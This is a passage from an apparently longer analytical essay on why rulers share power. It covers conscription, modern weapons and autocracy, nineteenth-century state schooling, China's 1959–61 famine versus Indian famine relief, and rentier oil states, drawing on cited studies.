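Many governments raised conscript armies and gave their soldiers no real say in how they were ruled. Prussia had universal conscription for nearly six decades before Bismarck gave all men over 25 the vote in the new German Empire in 1871, just after the war with France. Even then, the emperor, not parliament, chose the chancellor. Russia kept conscription under both the tsars and the Communists. In China, men fought for the Communists in the 1940s after a land reform had abolished landlords' privileges, and they got land instead of competitive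 elections.

Democracies have also offered soldiers rewards other than the vote. The United States gave pensions to Civil War veterans and generous benefits to Second World War veterans. During both world wars, governments raised taxes on the rich, partly to make the sacrifice seem fairer. A ruler who needs willing soldiers has to offer them something, but he can often choose a reward that threatens him less than the vote would.

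### Weapons that spread faster than prosperity

The economist Asger Wingender and the political scientist Jacob Hariri asked whether modern weapons have kept autocrats in power. University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023) introduces their research by comparing weapons from two periods. In the early nineteenth century, a skilled soldier could fire a flintlock musket two or three times a minute and might hit a target 75 metres away. In the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, Syria's government used combat helicopters against protesters.

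Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, traced the spread of 29 weapon technologies, from muskets to combat helicopters, through all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. They measured how advanced a country's weapons were by counting how many of the 29 it had adopted, including any it had since replaced.

The count records whether a government has a weapon but not how many it has. Hariri and Wingender (2025) argue in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* that this matters less than it might seem, because armies standardise their equipment quickly. Russia, for instance, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and produced two million within five years.

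The effect of weapons is hard to isolate in Western Europe because weapons and industry developed together. Krupp and Vickers were steelmakers before they were arms manufacturers. As governments acquired better guns, their people were also becoming richer and demanding more rights. Elsewhere, a ruler could import steel artillery long before his country could make steel. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, a summary of their research, Hariri and Wingender note that countries whose economies are centuries behind Western Europe's are often only decades behind in weapons. Researchers can therefore compare autocracies with similar incomes but different weapons.

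Autocracies with better weapons than the median autocracy at their income level were only about half as likely to become democracies. According to the University of Copenhagen, the yearly chance was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the worst-armed. Over thirty years, a country with a 2.6 percent yearly chance of democratising would have about a 55 percent chance of doing so, compared with about 32 percent for a country with a 1.3 percent yearly chance.

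This might only show that autocrats who are already secure can afford better weapons, or that frightened ones buy more of them. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's weapons from those of other countries, weighting nearby countries more heavily. A country close to early adopters tends to get new weapons sooner, whatever its ruler plans to do with them. If autocracies that have more advanced weapons because they are near early adopters also democratise less, the weapons are probably part of the cause.

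But this works only if other countries' weapons affect a country's politics solely through the weapons it acquires. That is a strong assumption, because neighbours also trade, fight and copy each other's revolutions.

Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same main results. They then gave older technologies less weight, so that a weapon adopted a century ago counted for a hundredth as much as one adopted last year. The estimates hardly changed in size, though some became less statistically certain. Leaving out any one country, decade or region also made little difference.

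The last test by Sen and colleagues raises more doubt about cause and effect. Hariri and Wingender had reported that their predictions of countries' weapons were unrelated to income, trade or war, which made their assumption more believable. Sen and colleagues shuffled the predictions 1,000 times. The shuffled predictions matched the strength of the real link with income once, with wars 21 times and with trade never. This suggests that the real links were not chance, and that other countries' weapons may be connected with democratisation in other ways. The test was crude, because shuffling also breaks up similarities between neighbouring countries and years, which can make chance links look significant. Still, there is stronger evidence for the pattern Hariri and Wingender found than for their explanation of it.

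Evidence from protests supports that explanation. Popular uprisings contributed to about two thirds of successful democratisations between 1820 and 2010. Using data from 1895 to 2019, Hariri and Wingender find that the start of a resistance movement raised the chance of democratisation the next year by 15 percentage points in autocracies with less advanced weapons. Where weapons were more advanced, the effect was small enough to be due to chance, and in later years it was about zero.

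Weapons are of little use to a ruler if his soldiers will not fire them. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, fell in 2011 despite the tanks in Cairo. Hariri and Wingender find that advanced weapons made every kind of regime change except military coups less likely. They also find that most of the gap between better-armed and worse-armed autocracies arose before the Second World War and after 1989, so weapons may have mattered less during the Cold War, or other influences may have mattered more.

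Some advanced weapons have also spread beyond governments. *The democratisation of asymmetry* (Burilkov) describes how precision missiles, which only powerful armies once had, have reached militias such as the Houthis in Yemen. These weapons help organised armed groups challenge governments, but they do little for unarmed protesters.

Modern weapons can reduce a ruler's need for officials as well as soldiers. They are expensive, but they destroy more per dollar and per soldier, so a government can defend itself with less tax revenue and fewer conscripts. Hariri and Wingender find that countries whose weapons were much more advanced than their economies invested less in censuses and had more corrupt and less competent bureaucracies. In the early states of the previous section, rulers with enough officials could do without councils. A ruler with imported weapons may be able to do without both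 councils and officials, though he will know less about his country.

### After the mass army

Since about 1970, a smaller need for soldiers and better weapons have both favoured autocrats. In the summary condition given earlier, the smaller need for soldiers lowers V, the value of an informed and empowered public. Better weapons raise S, the value of substitutes, and lower T, the expected loss from revolt. An autocrat today therefore has less reason to offer people the vote in return for fighting, and less to fear if he refuses it.

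Yet democracy spread widely during this period, so other pressures must have outweighed the decline of the mass army. Hariri and Wingender's result is consistent with this spread. Their comparison of autocracies in the same year can show that the better-armed ones changed less often, but not that democratisation should become rarer as all autocracies acquire better weapons.

Democracies that ended conscription mostly stayed democratic. Britain ended it in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and France, Italy and Spain followed after the Cold War. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to suffer coups or become authoritarian in other ways. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts took part in Chile's coup of 1973. French conscripts once helped defeat a revolt against President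 de Gaulle by refusing their officers' orders, but this was unusual. Professional officers run conscript armies too, and it is hard for conscripts to organise a refusal.

The need for soldiers may explain why governments first granted the vote, but not why people still have it. By the time these countries ended conscription, voters had parties and unions that would resist losing the vote, in line with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Their governments also still depended on taxpayers, because conscription is a tax paid in labour, and a government that ends it has to pay volunteers out of ordinary taxes. Even an army with precision weapons needs skilled people, at least until drones and automated forces can replace them.

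The survival of these democracies is a fairly weak test, however. Governments tend to end conscription when they feel safe from invasion, and most of these countries were rich and had held competitive elections for decades. Their governments no longer needed most citizens as soldiers but still depended on them as workers and taxpayers.

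## State schooling in the nineteenth century

Many of the governments that conscripted young men in the nineteenth century also began sending children to school. This required heavy spending on buildings, textbooks, trained teachers and inspectors, and unelected rulers had reason to fear the results. Yet most of the expansion in primary schooling happened under their rule. Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, notes that in both Europe and Latin America most children were already in primary school before democracy arrived.

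In those two regions, central governments began to fund, run or regulate primary schools about a century before their countries became democracies. Across all countries worldwide that became democracies, an average of about 60 percent of children were in primary school twenty years before the change, and 70 percent just before it. Democracy then made little difference to primary enrolment, except in the quarter of these countries where most children were not yet in school. In the other countries, it tended to expand secondary schooling, which nineteenth-century rulers had mostly reserved for the upper classes.

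Voters' demands therefore cannot explain most of the growth of primary schools. An unelected government might have paid for schools because it wanted skilled workers, willing soldiers or obedient subjects.

### Skilled workers for industry

The philosopher Ernest Gellner argued that industrial economies need mass schooling because their workers must communicate in a common language. The timing of early school expansion in Europe fits this argument poorly. Prussia and Austria began to expand primary schooling while they were still farming societies, and England, which led the Industrial Revolution, lagged behind the rest of Europe in schooling. Boix's finding that the first factories replaced artisans with unskilled workers makes this less surprising. Gellner's argument fits better in the twentieth century, when the Soviet Union in the 1930s and East Asian governments in the 1950s expanded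 primary schools to support their plans for industry.

What schools taught is further evidence. *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (Matus, 2025), a review of Paglayan's book *Raised to Obey* (2024), reports her finding that early industrial-era curricula concentrated on morals and gave little attention to technical skills or arithmetic. The book draws on enrolment figures from 42 countries. Employers may still have gained something, since a factory owner who mainly wanted punctual, obedient workers would have had little reason to object to such a curriculum.

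### Soldiers who would fight for a nation

In *Education and military rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019) assembled data on European countries over 150 years and on a larger group of countries since the Second World War. Governments that faced military threats invested more in education. Democratic institutions were associated with lower investment, although democracies responded more strongly to threats. These are associations, and a government that expects war changes many things at once. Still, the lower investment associated with democracy is some evidence against the view that mass schooling was mainly something an empowered public won for itself.

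*Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2020) offers a theory of why armies might lead to schools. In its model, an elite can motivate soldiers by promising them a share of the spoils. This works for a small army, but each additional soldier shrinks everyone's share. The elite can instead provide public goods that soldiers would lose if the enemy won.

Suppose a victory brings in 100 units of loot and a soldier will fight hard for 2 units. An army of 10 then costs the elite 20 units, but an army of 45 costs 90 and leaves the elite only 10. Suppose also that the elite could instead provide public services that cost 40 units in total and are worth 2 units to each soldier, however large the army. These services become cheaper than sharing loot once the army has more than 20 men. The growth of mass armies would therefore have pushed elites toward public services.

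Services motivate soldiers only if the enemy would not provide equally good ones. People who live far from the capital and speak another language may not care much which government rules them. Teaching them the national language and culture makes them value their own government more, which gives them more to fight for. In the model, the elite spends nothing on this teaching in peacetime because its members live in the capital and already like what the government provides.

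Schools don't fit the example perfectly, since every additional pupil needs a desk and a teacher's time. Alesina and colleagues assume that public goods cost the same however many people use them, though they expect similar results if this is only partly true.

In the model, a government also has a cheaper option, which is to teach people to hate the enemy. This makes defeat seem worse without improving life under their own government. Alesina and colleagues find that elites choose this when they collect too little tax to compete with the enemy's public services. A ruler who needs a mass army therefore has a reason to shape what people believe, but won't always benefit from giving them anything useful.

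European budgets changed roughly as the model predicts. Alesina and colleagues cite figures showing that defence, courts and police took about 60 percent of government spending on average in 1850–1870 and 31 percent in 1920–1938, as spending on transport, health and education grew. But many more people could vote by the later period, and voters want such services too.

The military explanation fits some of the earliest school laws poorly. Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, at the end of the Seven Years' War, but Paglayan points out that King Frederick II had approved similar plans in 1754, before the war began. France passed its first major primary school law in 1833, during peacetime. Both laws also came well before railways made armies of millions possible. In Latin America, wars between states made up only about a quarter of all wars from 1810 to 1900.

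### Schooling after revolts

Paglayan argues that governments turned to schools because they feared their own people. Acemoglu and Robinson describe elites as choosing between repression and concessions. She adds a third option, indoctrination, which is slower but might prevent the next revolt. In quiet times, schools look like an unnecessary expense, but a revolt can persuade elites that the poor are more dangerous, or their own troops less reliable, than they had thought. In France, for example, members of the National Guard joined the unrest of 1830–1832. France passed a school law in 1833, and enrolment rose from 32 percent in 1832 to 71 percent by 1848.

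To test the argument more widely, Paglayan collected primary enrolment rates for 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. Twenty-three of them had a civil war that she could study, and 12 of those wars took place under undemocratic governments. In those 12 countries, enrolment averaged 20 percent just before the war and 32 percent twenty years after it. Using countries without a civil war to estimate what would have happened anyway, she attributes 11.2 percentage points of enrolment to the war. Banking crises had no such effect, so the increase is not a general response to national emergencies. The result also does not depend on wars that brought liberals to power.

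Twelve wars is a small sample, and Paglayan acknowledges that other changes in these countries could have raised enrolment at the same time. Enrolment also depends on whether parents want to send their children to school, so a rise may not reflect a government's motives. She therefore examined one war in detail.

### Chile after the civil war of 1859

Chile's constitution of 1833 left primary schools to the towns and gave the vote only to wealthy men who could read, so a poor miner who learned to read still could not vote. In the 1840s Domingo Sarmiento, an exiled Argentine politician, began arguing that primary schools could cure the masses of their violent habits. The government let him found a teacher training college and sent him abroad to study other countries' schools, but bills for a national school system failed in 1843 and 1849. A civil war in 1851 changed little. It was a conflict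 among conservative leaders in which ordinary people took hardly any part.

The war of 1859 was more frightening. Radical liberals in Atacama, a northern mining province, wanted lower taxes on copper and silver exports, a weaker president and no Church involvement in government. They mobilised local people and at first outnumbered government troops four to one, but lost in May.

President Manuel Montt mentioned primary schools only briefly in his speeches to Congress in 1857 and 1858, and seemed satisfied with their progress. A month after the war, he blamed the disorder on the "evil passions" and ignorance of the masses. He told Congress that its most urgent task was to create schools that would enlighten them by "correcting their bad habits and teaching them proper behavior".

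Congress passed a national school law the next year. It abolished fees in public schools, set a national curriculum of moral and religious teaching, and created a central inspectorate. The government distributed textbooks, in which children read that "if you are a subject, you must obey and behave well". Enrolment rose from 12.3 to 19 percent in the decade after the government began to carry out the law in 1863.

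The central government's new schools went disproportionately to Atacama. Paglayan estimates that the province would have had 26 percent fewer schools if it had not challenged the government. Provinces that had rebelled but quickly lost gained hardly more than provinces that had stayed quiet. She considers several other reasons for favouring Atacama:

| Possible reason | What it would predict | What happened |
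|---|---|---|
| To appease the rebels | Secular schools | Strongly Catholic schools |
| To help the mines | Similar growth in Coquimbo, the mining province next door | Less growth in Coquimbo |
| To prepare for a foreign war | Growth where soldiers were most needed | Fastest growth in 1864, a year before war with Spain, with no clear military reason to choose Atacama |
| To spend new revenue | Rising government income | Falling income from 1859 to 1864 |

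This is good evidence about motives, though much of it comes from one province. Montt was also trying to persuade a Congress of wealthy men to pay for schools, so his speeches show which argument he expected to work on them. Even after a decade of growth, four in five children were not enrolled, so the textbooks never reached most of those he feared would grow up to rebel.

### Trained people and informed people

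Schooling can train people to read, count and follow instructions without creating an informed public. A government may need soldiers, clerks and workers with this training even if it doesn't need anyone who can judge its conduct.

Frederick II of Prussia wanted country children to learn enough religion and morals that they would "neither steal nor murder", but he complained that if they learned too much, they would run off to the cities and want to become clerks. His advisers wanted schools to teach that resisting authority was a rebellion against God. Johann Felbiger, who wrote some of Prussia's school reforms, thought teaching worked better than force because pupils who believed in obedience would obey when nobody was there to make them.

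In the summary condition given earlier, such schools raise S, the value of substitutes, because a ruler gets useful workers and soldiers without having to tolerate an informed public. If the lessons in obedience succeed, they also lower T, the expected loss from revolt. Both changes make a ruler less likely to share power. But such schools may do little to solve the ruler's information problem, because teachers commonly punished pupils for questioning them, which prepared pupils poorly for reporting a dishonest governor.

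Governments tried to limit schooling to training. They prescribed textbooks, checked teachers' moral character and sent inspectors into classrooms. Most children's education ended with primary school. But central control alone does not prove that a government wanted obedience. *The Political Origins of Primary Education Systems* (Ansell and Lindvall, 2013), which studied school systems between 1870 and 1939, found that liberal and social democratic governments centralised them too.

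### What people did with their schooling

Teaching people to read a catechism also enabled them to read political pamphlets. Paglayan does not claim that schools succeeded in producing obedience, and she accepts that they may have done the opposite. Matus thinks she pays too little attention to teachers, parents and pupils, who often had their own aims. In Austria-Hungary, for instance, Czech-language schools helped revive a national culture separate from the empire's official one.

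In Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, the historian Jonathan Zimmerman makes a similar objection to Paglayan's book. Many poor Americans welcomed schools as a way to improve their lives, and leading radicals and reformers such as the abolitionist Frederick Douglass and the socialist Eugene Debs campaigned for them. Thomas Jefferson valued schools for keeping order, but he also hoped they would teach citizens to watch their leaders.

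The United States is an exception to the usual order of events. Almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the campaign for public schools began, and the country never adopted a national curriculum. In the South, Black men gained the vote after the Civil War and pressed state governments to create school systems. When most of them later lost the vote, state governments faced less pressure and did less to provide schools, and philanthropists replaced state officials as the main builders of schools there.

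The evidence that schooling made people more politically active is mixed. Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors found in 2005 that growth in education did not predict when countries would become democratic. In an experiment in Kenya, scholarships that kept girls in school made them more independent at home as young women, but no more active in politics. Lessons can also shape students' opinions as a government wants. A curriculum reform in China in the 2000s moved students' opinions of markets and of their political system closer to the official view.

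Schooling had been compulsory in rural Prussia for about 150 years before Germany became a full democracy, which happened only with defeat and revolution in 1918. Literacy may have helped people organise during that crisis, but it had not given them the power to dismiss their government before then.

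## Famine in China and famine relief in India

A government can school, conscript and tax its people and still not hear from them when something goes badly wrong. Famine is a good test of how much this matters because people nearby can hardly fail to notice it. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961, most of them in the countryside. India was about as poor as China in 1950 and often had bad harvests, but it has had no famine on a comparable scale since independence in 1947.

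The economist Amartya Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, argues that this difference was political. He finds no case of a substantial famine in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Part of his explanation is that newspapers and opposition politicians tell a government where people are going hungry. The other part is that ministers and generals, who do not starve in a famine themselves, have an incentive to prevent one if voters can read about it and dismiss them.

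A government can know about a famine and still lack the incentive to relieve it, as Bengal's did in 1943. From the 1880s, British India had Famine Codes, which told officials what relief to provide once they declared a famine. *Food and Freedom* (Sen, 1987) reports that Bengal's governor admitted in an internal message that he had not declared a famine because the Code would then have obliged him to act. The authorities also controlled the press. In the South African reporter Grootes's retelling, relief came only after the editor of the *Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, publicized the famine.

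Independent India kept much the same relief system. People usually starve because they have lost the income to buy food, so the government hires them on public works, often for cash, and releases grain from its stocks. During a drought in 1973, the state of Maharashtra grew about a third as much cereal per head as the Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara, where there was famine. Even with grain from elsewhere, Maharashtra had only about half as much to eat per head as the Sahel. Sen considers this a case where the government averted a famine, and thinks elections and newspapers put pressure on it that had been missing when the British ran the Famine Codes.

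### How China's government took too much grain

By the late 1950s, the Chinese government controlled the whole food supply. About 80 percent of the population worked in agriculture, farming collectively and eating in communal kitchens. They could not legally store grain, sell it or move away, so if a harvest failed, only the government could help them.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, describe how the government decided how much of the harvest to take. A committee of about seven leaders made nearly all the decisions. Early each year, it set targets for the provinces, which divided them among prefectures and then counties. The government aimed to take everything beyond what peasants needed for food and seed. But officials often needed more than a year to check a harvest, so targets were usually based on figures at least two years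 old. Collectives had to deliver the set amount even if it left them with too little to eat.

The disaster then unfolded over about four years:

- **1957–1958:** A purge of supposed rightists sent many able officials away for re-education, leaving fewer statisticians to estimate the next harvests.
- **1958:** Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that moved workers and resources from farming into industry. Some local leaders reported larger harvests than they had, because they felt pressure to meet targets or wanted promotion.
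- **July 1959:** The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of food shortages at a leadership meeting. He is the only senior leader known to have done so. His colleagues did not act on the warning, and Mao dismissed him.
- **Autumn 1959:** Grain output per head fell by about 15 percent, but the share that the government took rose by 28 percent from the previous year's level.
- **Early 1960:** Village stores ran out. Deaths peaked that spring.
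- **Summer 1960:** The government began to respond, sending workers back to the villages and allowing families to cook and grow some food for themselves.
- **1961:** It finally sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tons of reserves and began importing more grain than it exported.

The government had built up those reserves as insurance against natural disasters, so it had grain in store while people starved.

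The central government later blamed local leaders for exaggerating their harvests. But local leaders had also often underreported them to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and the government had campaigned against this for years, so a truthful report of a poor harvest looked like an attempt to hide grain. This made the ruler's information problem particularly bad, because central leaders did not believe even the people who risked telling them the truth. When central leaders heard of shortages, some concluded that villages were not enforcing collective farming strictly enough.

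Mao seems to have understood part of this afterwards. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes him as saying that without democracy "you have no understanding of what is happening down below". By democracy, he meant ideas reaching the leadership from the masses, not elections that he could lose, and he wanted this to achieve "true centralism".

### Why productive regions suffered most

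Meng and colleagues find that the countryside as a whole still had enough food after the bad harvest and heavy grain collection, so these alone do not explain the famine. They estimate that people needed an average of 804 calories a day to stay alive and 1,871 to do heavy work and raise healthy children. The 1959 harvest provided 2,421 calories per person per day across China, and the rural population still had about 2,329 per person after the government took its share.

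These figures come from official statistics, which the government corrected after Mao's death, and they do not account for grain that communal kitchens wasted. But only large errors would reverse the conclusion. The government would have had to take 73 percent of the 1959 harvest, three to four times the share it reported taking, to push the average rural food supply below the survival level. So some places must have had far less food than others.

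During China's famine, provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates, although the two had no clear link in ordinary years. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, Meng and colleagues estimated harvests from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors in 511 counties. Counties with better natural conditions for grain had fewer survivors among people born around the time of the famine.

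Fixed targets can explain this pattern. In an example from Meng and colleagues, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of grain. Harvests are normal four years in five and 20 percent smaller everywhere in the fifth. The government wants everyone to have the same amount on average, so it takes 106 tons from the better region and 29 from the poorer one every year, whatever they harvest.

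| | Better region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Left after collection | 144 | 141 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 |
| Left after collection | 94 | 107 |

In a bad year, the better region loses 50 tons and the poorer one 34, but both still owe the same amount, so the better region starves. Together, the two regions still have 201 tons, just enough for both, and the city has 134. Nobody would need to die if the government could adjust its demands after the harvest.

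To estimate how many deaths this caused, Meng and colleagues used figures at least two years old to predict what officials would have expected each province to harvest, then compared that with the estimated harvest. Death rates rose where harvests fell well short of expectations. By this rough estimate from 19 provinces, the inflexible system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths. Another study they cite attributes about 16 percent to radical provincial leaders who took more grain.

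This explanation holds even if nobody lied, though exaggerated reports would have made the shortages worse. Fixed targets helped a government that distrusted its local officials, who had little to gain from misreporting a harvest if the report did not change what they owed. But this also meant that an honest report of a poor harvest did not reduce what they owed. Medieval kings who could not measure a harvest had to ask somebody before taxing it, whereas China had enough bureaucratic capacity, meaning the ability to supervise places through paid staff and records, to collect grain without the villages' consent. It did not have enough capacity to know how much grain the villages had left.

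### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

China and India differed in their economic systems as well as in press freedom and elections. Indians could buy and sell food or leave a stricken district, while Chinese peasants could not. More than 60 percent of all famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in countries without market economies, and the two other famines that Meng and colleagues list, in the Soviet Union and North Korea, also happened under central planning. Comparing China and India therefore cannot separate the effect of lacking a free press and elections from the effect of central planning.

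Comparing Indian states avoids this problem, since they had the same constitution and broadly similar economic systems. In *The political economy of government responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess (2002) studied 16 large states using data from 1958 to 1992. They looked at how much subsidised food state governments distributed when food production fell, and how much they spent on disaster relief when floods damaged crops.

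State governments responded more strongly to falls in food production where more people bought newspapers. In a state with median newspaper circulation per head, a 10 percent fall in food production was associated with a 1 percent rise in food distribution. In a state with higher circulation than three quarters of the others, the rise was 2.28 percent. Overall, 1 percent higher circulation was associated with 2.4 percent more food distribution and 5.5 percent more spending on disaster relief.

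The link came mainly from newspapers in regional languages rather than English or Hindi. This fits Sen's argument, because a local paper is more likely to report a failed harvest nearby and to be read by the people affected. State governments also did more where voters had more power over them, for instance where turnout was high and the governing party led its rivals narrowly.

States with many newspaper readers may differ in other ways that help people get relief, such as how well residents can organise. The study also measures what governments provided, not how many people they saved. Still, it suggests that the amount of information and competition matters even among democracies, which a simple comparison with China could not show.

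### Hunger in democracies, and autocracies without famine

Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that India did have a famine after independence, in the state of Bihar in 1966–67. Nine of its 17 districts produced less than half their normal harvest. In the worst-hit areas, labourers ate about 1,210 calories a day, while farmers ate 1,840. The death rate in 1967 was 13.9 per thousand, compared with about 10 in a normal year. In a state of roughly 50 million people, that would mean nearly 200,000 extra deaths, though such figures are uncertain. The economist Jean Drèze, who has often written with Sen, thought there was very little evidence for India's claims of success in Bihar.

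If these figures are even roughly right, Sen's rule holds only with a generous reading of "substantial". However, Bihar's government declared a famine in April 1967, and nothing there approached China's three years of official denial.

Sudan is a harder case for Sen's argument. It had competitive elections and a free press when a severe famine struck its south in 1986–89. But southerners had too few seats in the national assembly, and the press largely ignored them. The government could let them starve with little political risk because most of the people who could punish it lived elsewhere. Elections protect people from famine only if the hungry, or others who care about them, have enough votes to threaten the government.

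A press can also help without full democracy. During the famine of 1973–74 in northern Nigeria, newspapers helped bring aid to the region under an authoritarian government. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argues that newspapers in Zimbabwe, unlike those in Burma, would have reported a famine even though the authorities harassed journalists and censorship was widespread.

India's democracy has done much less about ordinary hunger. Sen estimates that India had about 3.8 million more deaths in 1985 than it would have had with China's death rates. At that rate, India's extra deaths over eight years would exceed the 29.5 million deaths he attributes to the Chinese famine. Life expectancy was then 69 in China and 56 in India. China achieved most of this lead before its 1979 market reforms, by extending health care and food distribution to poor people who could not vote its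 leaders out.

One reason is that chronic malnutrition rarely makes news. A famine begins at a particular time and place, and journalists can ask who failed to stop it. When about half the children in a country are underfed every year, newspapers have nothing new to report, and no single minister is obviously to blame. Ending chronic malnutrition also takes far more than a few months of public works.

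Some autocracies avoided famine too. In *Amartya Sen on China and India* (2013), Sen accepts that the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan made good decisions without much public debate, but he attributes this to luck, because the authoritarian governments of North Korea and Cambodia did not. But South Korea's rulers also faced frequent student protests, which may have given them some of the incentive that elections provide elsewhere.

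China has had no famine since 1961, though it still has no free press or competitive national elections. Its autocratic government learned from the catastrophe, but only after millions of people had died. It cut the share of grain it took to about 10 percent by 1965, kept importing grain and did not bring back the most extreme policies of the Great Leap. Meng and colleagues also note that later harvests never fell as far as the 1959 harvest did.

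### How the Communist Party survived

The famine hit the peasants whose support had brought the Communists to power. The party had promised to end famines, and some village leaders handed over their grain in 1959 because they trusted it to send food back. Yet the party stayed in power after the famine.

Peasants were weak and scattered, and the government stopped them from moving. Townspeople, who lived much closer to the centres of power, received reduced rations but usually enough to survive. The government also limited reports of the famine and played down the number of deaths, so people in a starving village could hardly find out how many other villages were starving. In the summary condition given earlier, the famine seems to have done little to raise T, the ruler's expected loss from revolt, despite the enormous harm it did to the country.

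The party then ran campaigns to persuade people that bad weather and corrupt officials were responsible. It let peasants punish local leaders for what had happened in their villages. Mao remained chairman of the party until he died in 1976.

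## Oil states and revenue without taxpayers

China's government depended on what peasants grew, so the famine deprived it of workers and harvests it needed. A government funded by oil loses much less when its people are hungry, ill or badly schooled, because a small workforce, often partly foreign, can produce the oil, and foreign buyers pay for it.

A rentier state relies mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes on its people's work. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. Hazem Beblawi later added that only a few people in such a state produce this income, while most only help distribute or spend it. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) lists seven Arab states, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, where oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue. These states are the closest existing test of whether a government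 that can prosper without its people's work still gives them a say. A later section compares income from oil with income from AI.

### How oil income might help a ruler

Medieval kings who needed taxes had to ask for them and listen to the people they asked. A government with enough oil money can tax its people lightly or not at all. Its people then have less reason to ask where the money goes, and little or no tax to withhold if they object to how it is spent. Scholars of the Middle East described this as "no representation without taxation", reversing the old slogan.

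Specialists disagree about how well this argument fits the Middle East. One study that Ross cites found that Jordanians pressed harder for representation in the 1980s, after foreign aid and money from workers abroad had fallen. But John Waterbury found little evidence that taxes had ever led people in the region to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but no campaigns for democracy.

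Oil money also pays for co-optation, which means keeping people quiet by giving them benefits or a limited say. People who depend on a ruler for jobs, subsidies and contracts are less likely to form independent groups. In Kuwait and Qatar, oil made rulers less accountable to the merchants, who had been the main independent group. Kiren Chaudhry argues that Middle Eastern governments deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions in the 1970s. Ruth First, who studied Libya, saw that the state's businesses left little room for others, but she saw no consistent policy of destroying independent institutions.

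If benefits fail to win public support, a government can use oil revenue to pay for force. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

Oil may also give a government less reason to develop its people's skills. Economic growth usually moves people into factories and offices and keeps their children in school longer. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that educated people find it easier to organise, and that skilled workers have more bargaining power with elites. Oil can make a country rich without producing many educated, skilled workers.

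In the summary condition above, oil raises S, the value of substitutes, because it gives the ruler revenue without taxpayers. Its effect on T, the expected loss from revolt, is less clear. Oil money pays for benefits and police, which make a revolt less likely, but it also gives the ruler more to lose and rebels more to win. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and still fell in 1979. Theda Skocpol, whom Smith and Waldner quote in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, thought oil had let him rule without allying with any independent social class, so none had a stake in saving him.

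### Whether oil states became democratic less often

Ross tested the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared fuel exports as a share of each economy with how democratic the country was five years later. He adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and how democratic the country had been at the start. He estimated that fuel exports worth about 45 percent of the economy, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait in 1995, would lower a country's score on a ten-point democracy scale by 1.5 points.

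Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the rentier argument, because farming employs many people and most of its income goes to them or to private firms. Exports of metals and ores had an effect at least as large as oil's.

His evidence on how oil does this is weaker. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent when he adjusted for government revenue from personal and corporate taxes, by about 7 percent when he adjusted for government spending, and by about 6 percent when he adjusted for military spending. Even added together, these leave most of the effect unexplained. Adjusting for education did not change the main result, which gives little support to the idea that oil works mainly by holding back schooling.

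A more serious weakness, reported in one of Ross's footnotes, is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Oil countries may have been less democratic for some lasting reason unrelated to oil.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on this kind of comparison, using data from as far back as 1800 for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In eight of them, democracy tended to decline as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. A larger analysis of 163 countries, which also adjusted for lasting differences between them, linked oil to slightly more democracy.

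Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran this analysis with the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that most of those two centuries provide no evidence about oil's effects. No country produced oil worth $100 per person a year, in constant dollars, until Mexico did in 1918. Only four countries produced that much in 1949, but 49 did by 2006.

Before the 1970s, most governments of oil-exporting countries also received a much smaller share of the oil profits. Seven Western companies dominated the world oil trade and kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept new terms. According to one estimate, the producing governments' share of profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil helps rulers by freeing them from dependence on taxpayers, the effect should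 have begun at about this time.

Andersen and Ross therefore let the effect of oil differ before and after 1980:

| Study | Data | Main comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | 113 countries, 1971–1997 | Countries with more and less oil | Less democracy with more oil |
| Haber and Menaldo | Up to 163 countries, 1800–2006 | Each country with itself over time | No harm from oil |
| Andersen and Ross | The same | The same, but with a separate effect after 1980 | No clear harm before about 1980, then less democracy with more oil |

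They also objected to studying resource-rich countries alone. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states moved further and faster. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships became democracies at almost the same rate whether or not they had much oil. After 1980, dictatorships without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil states.

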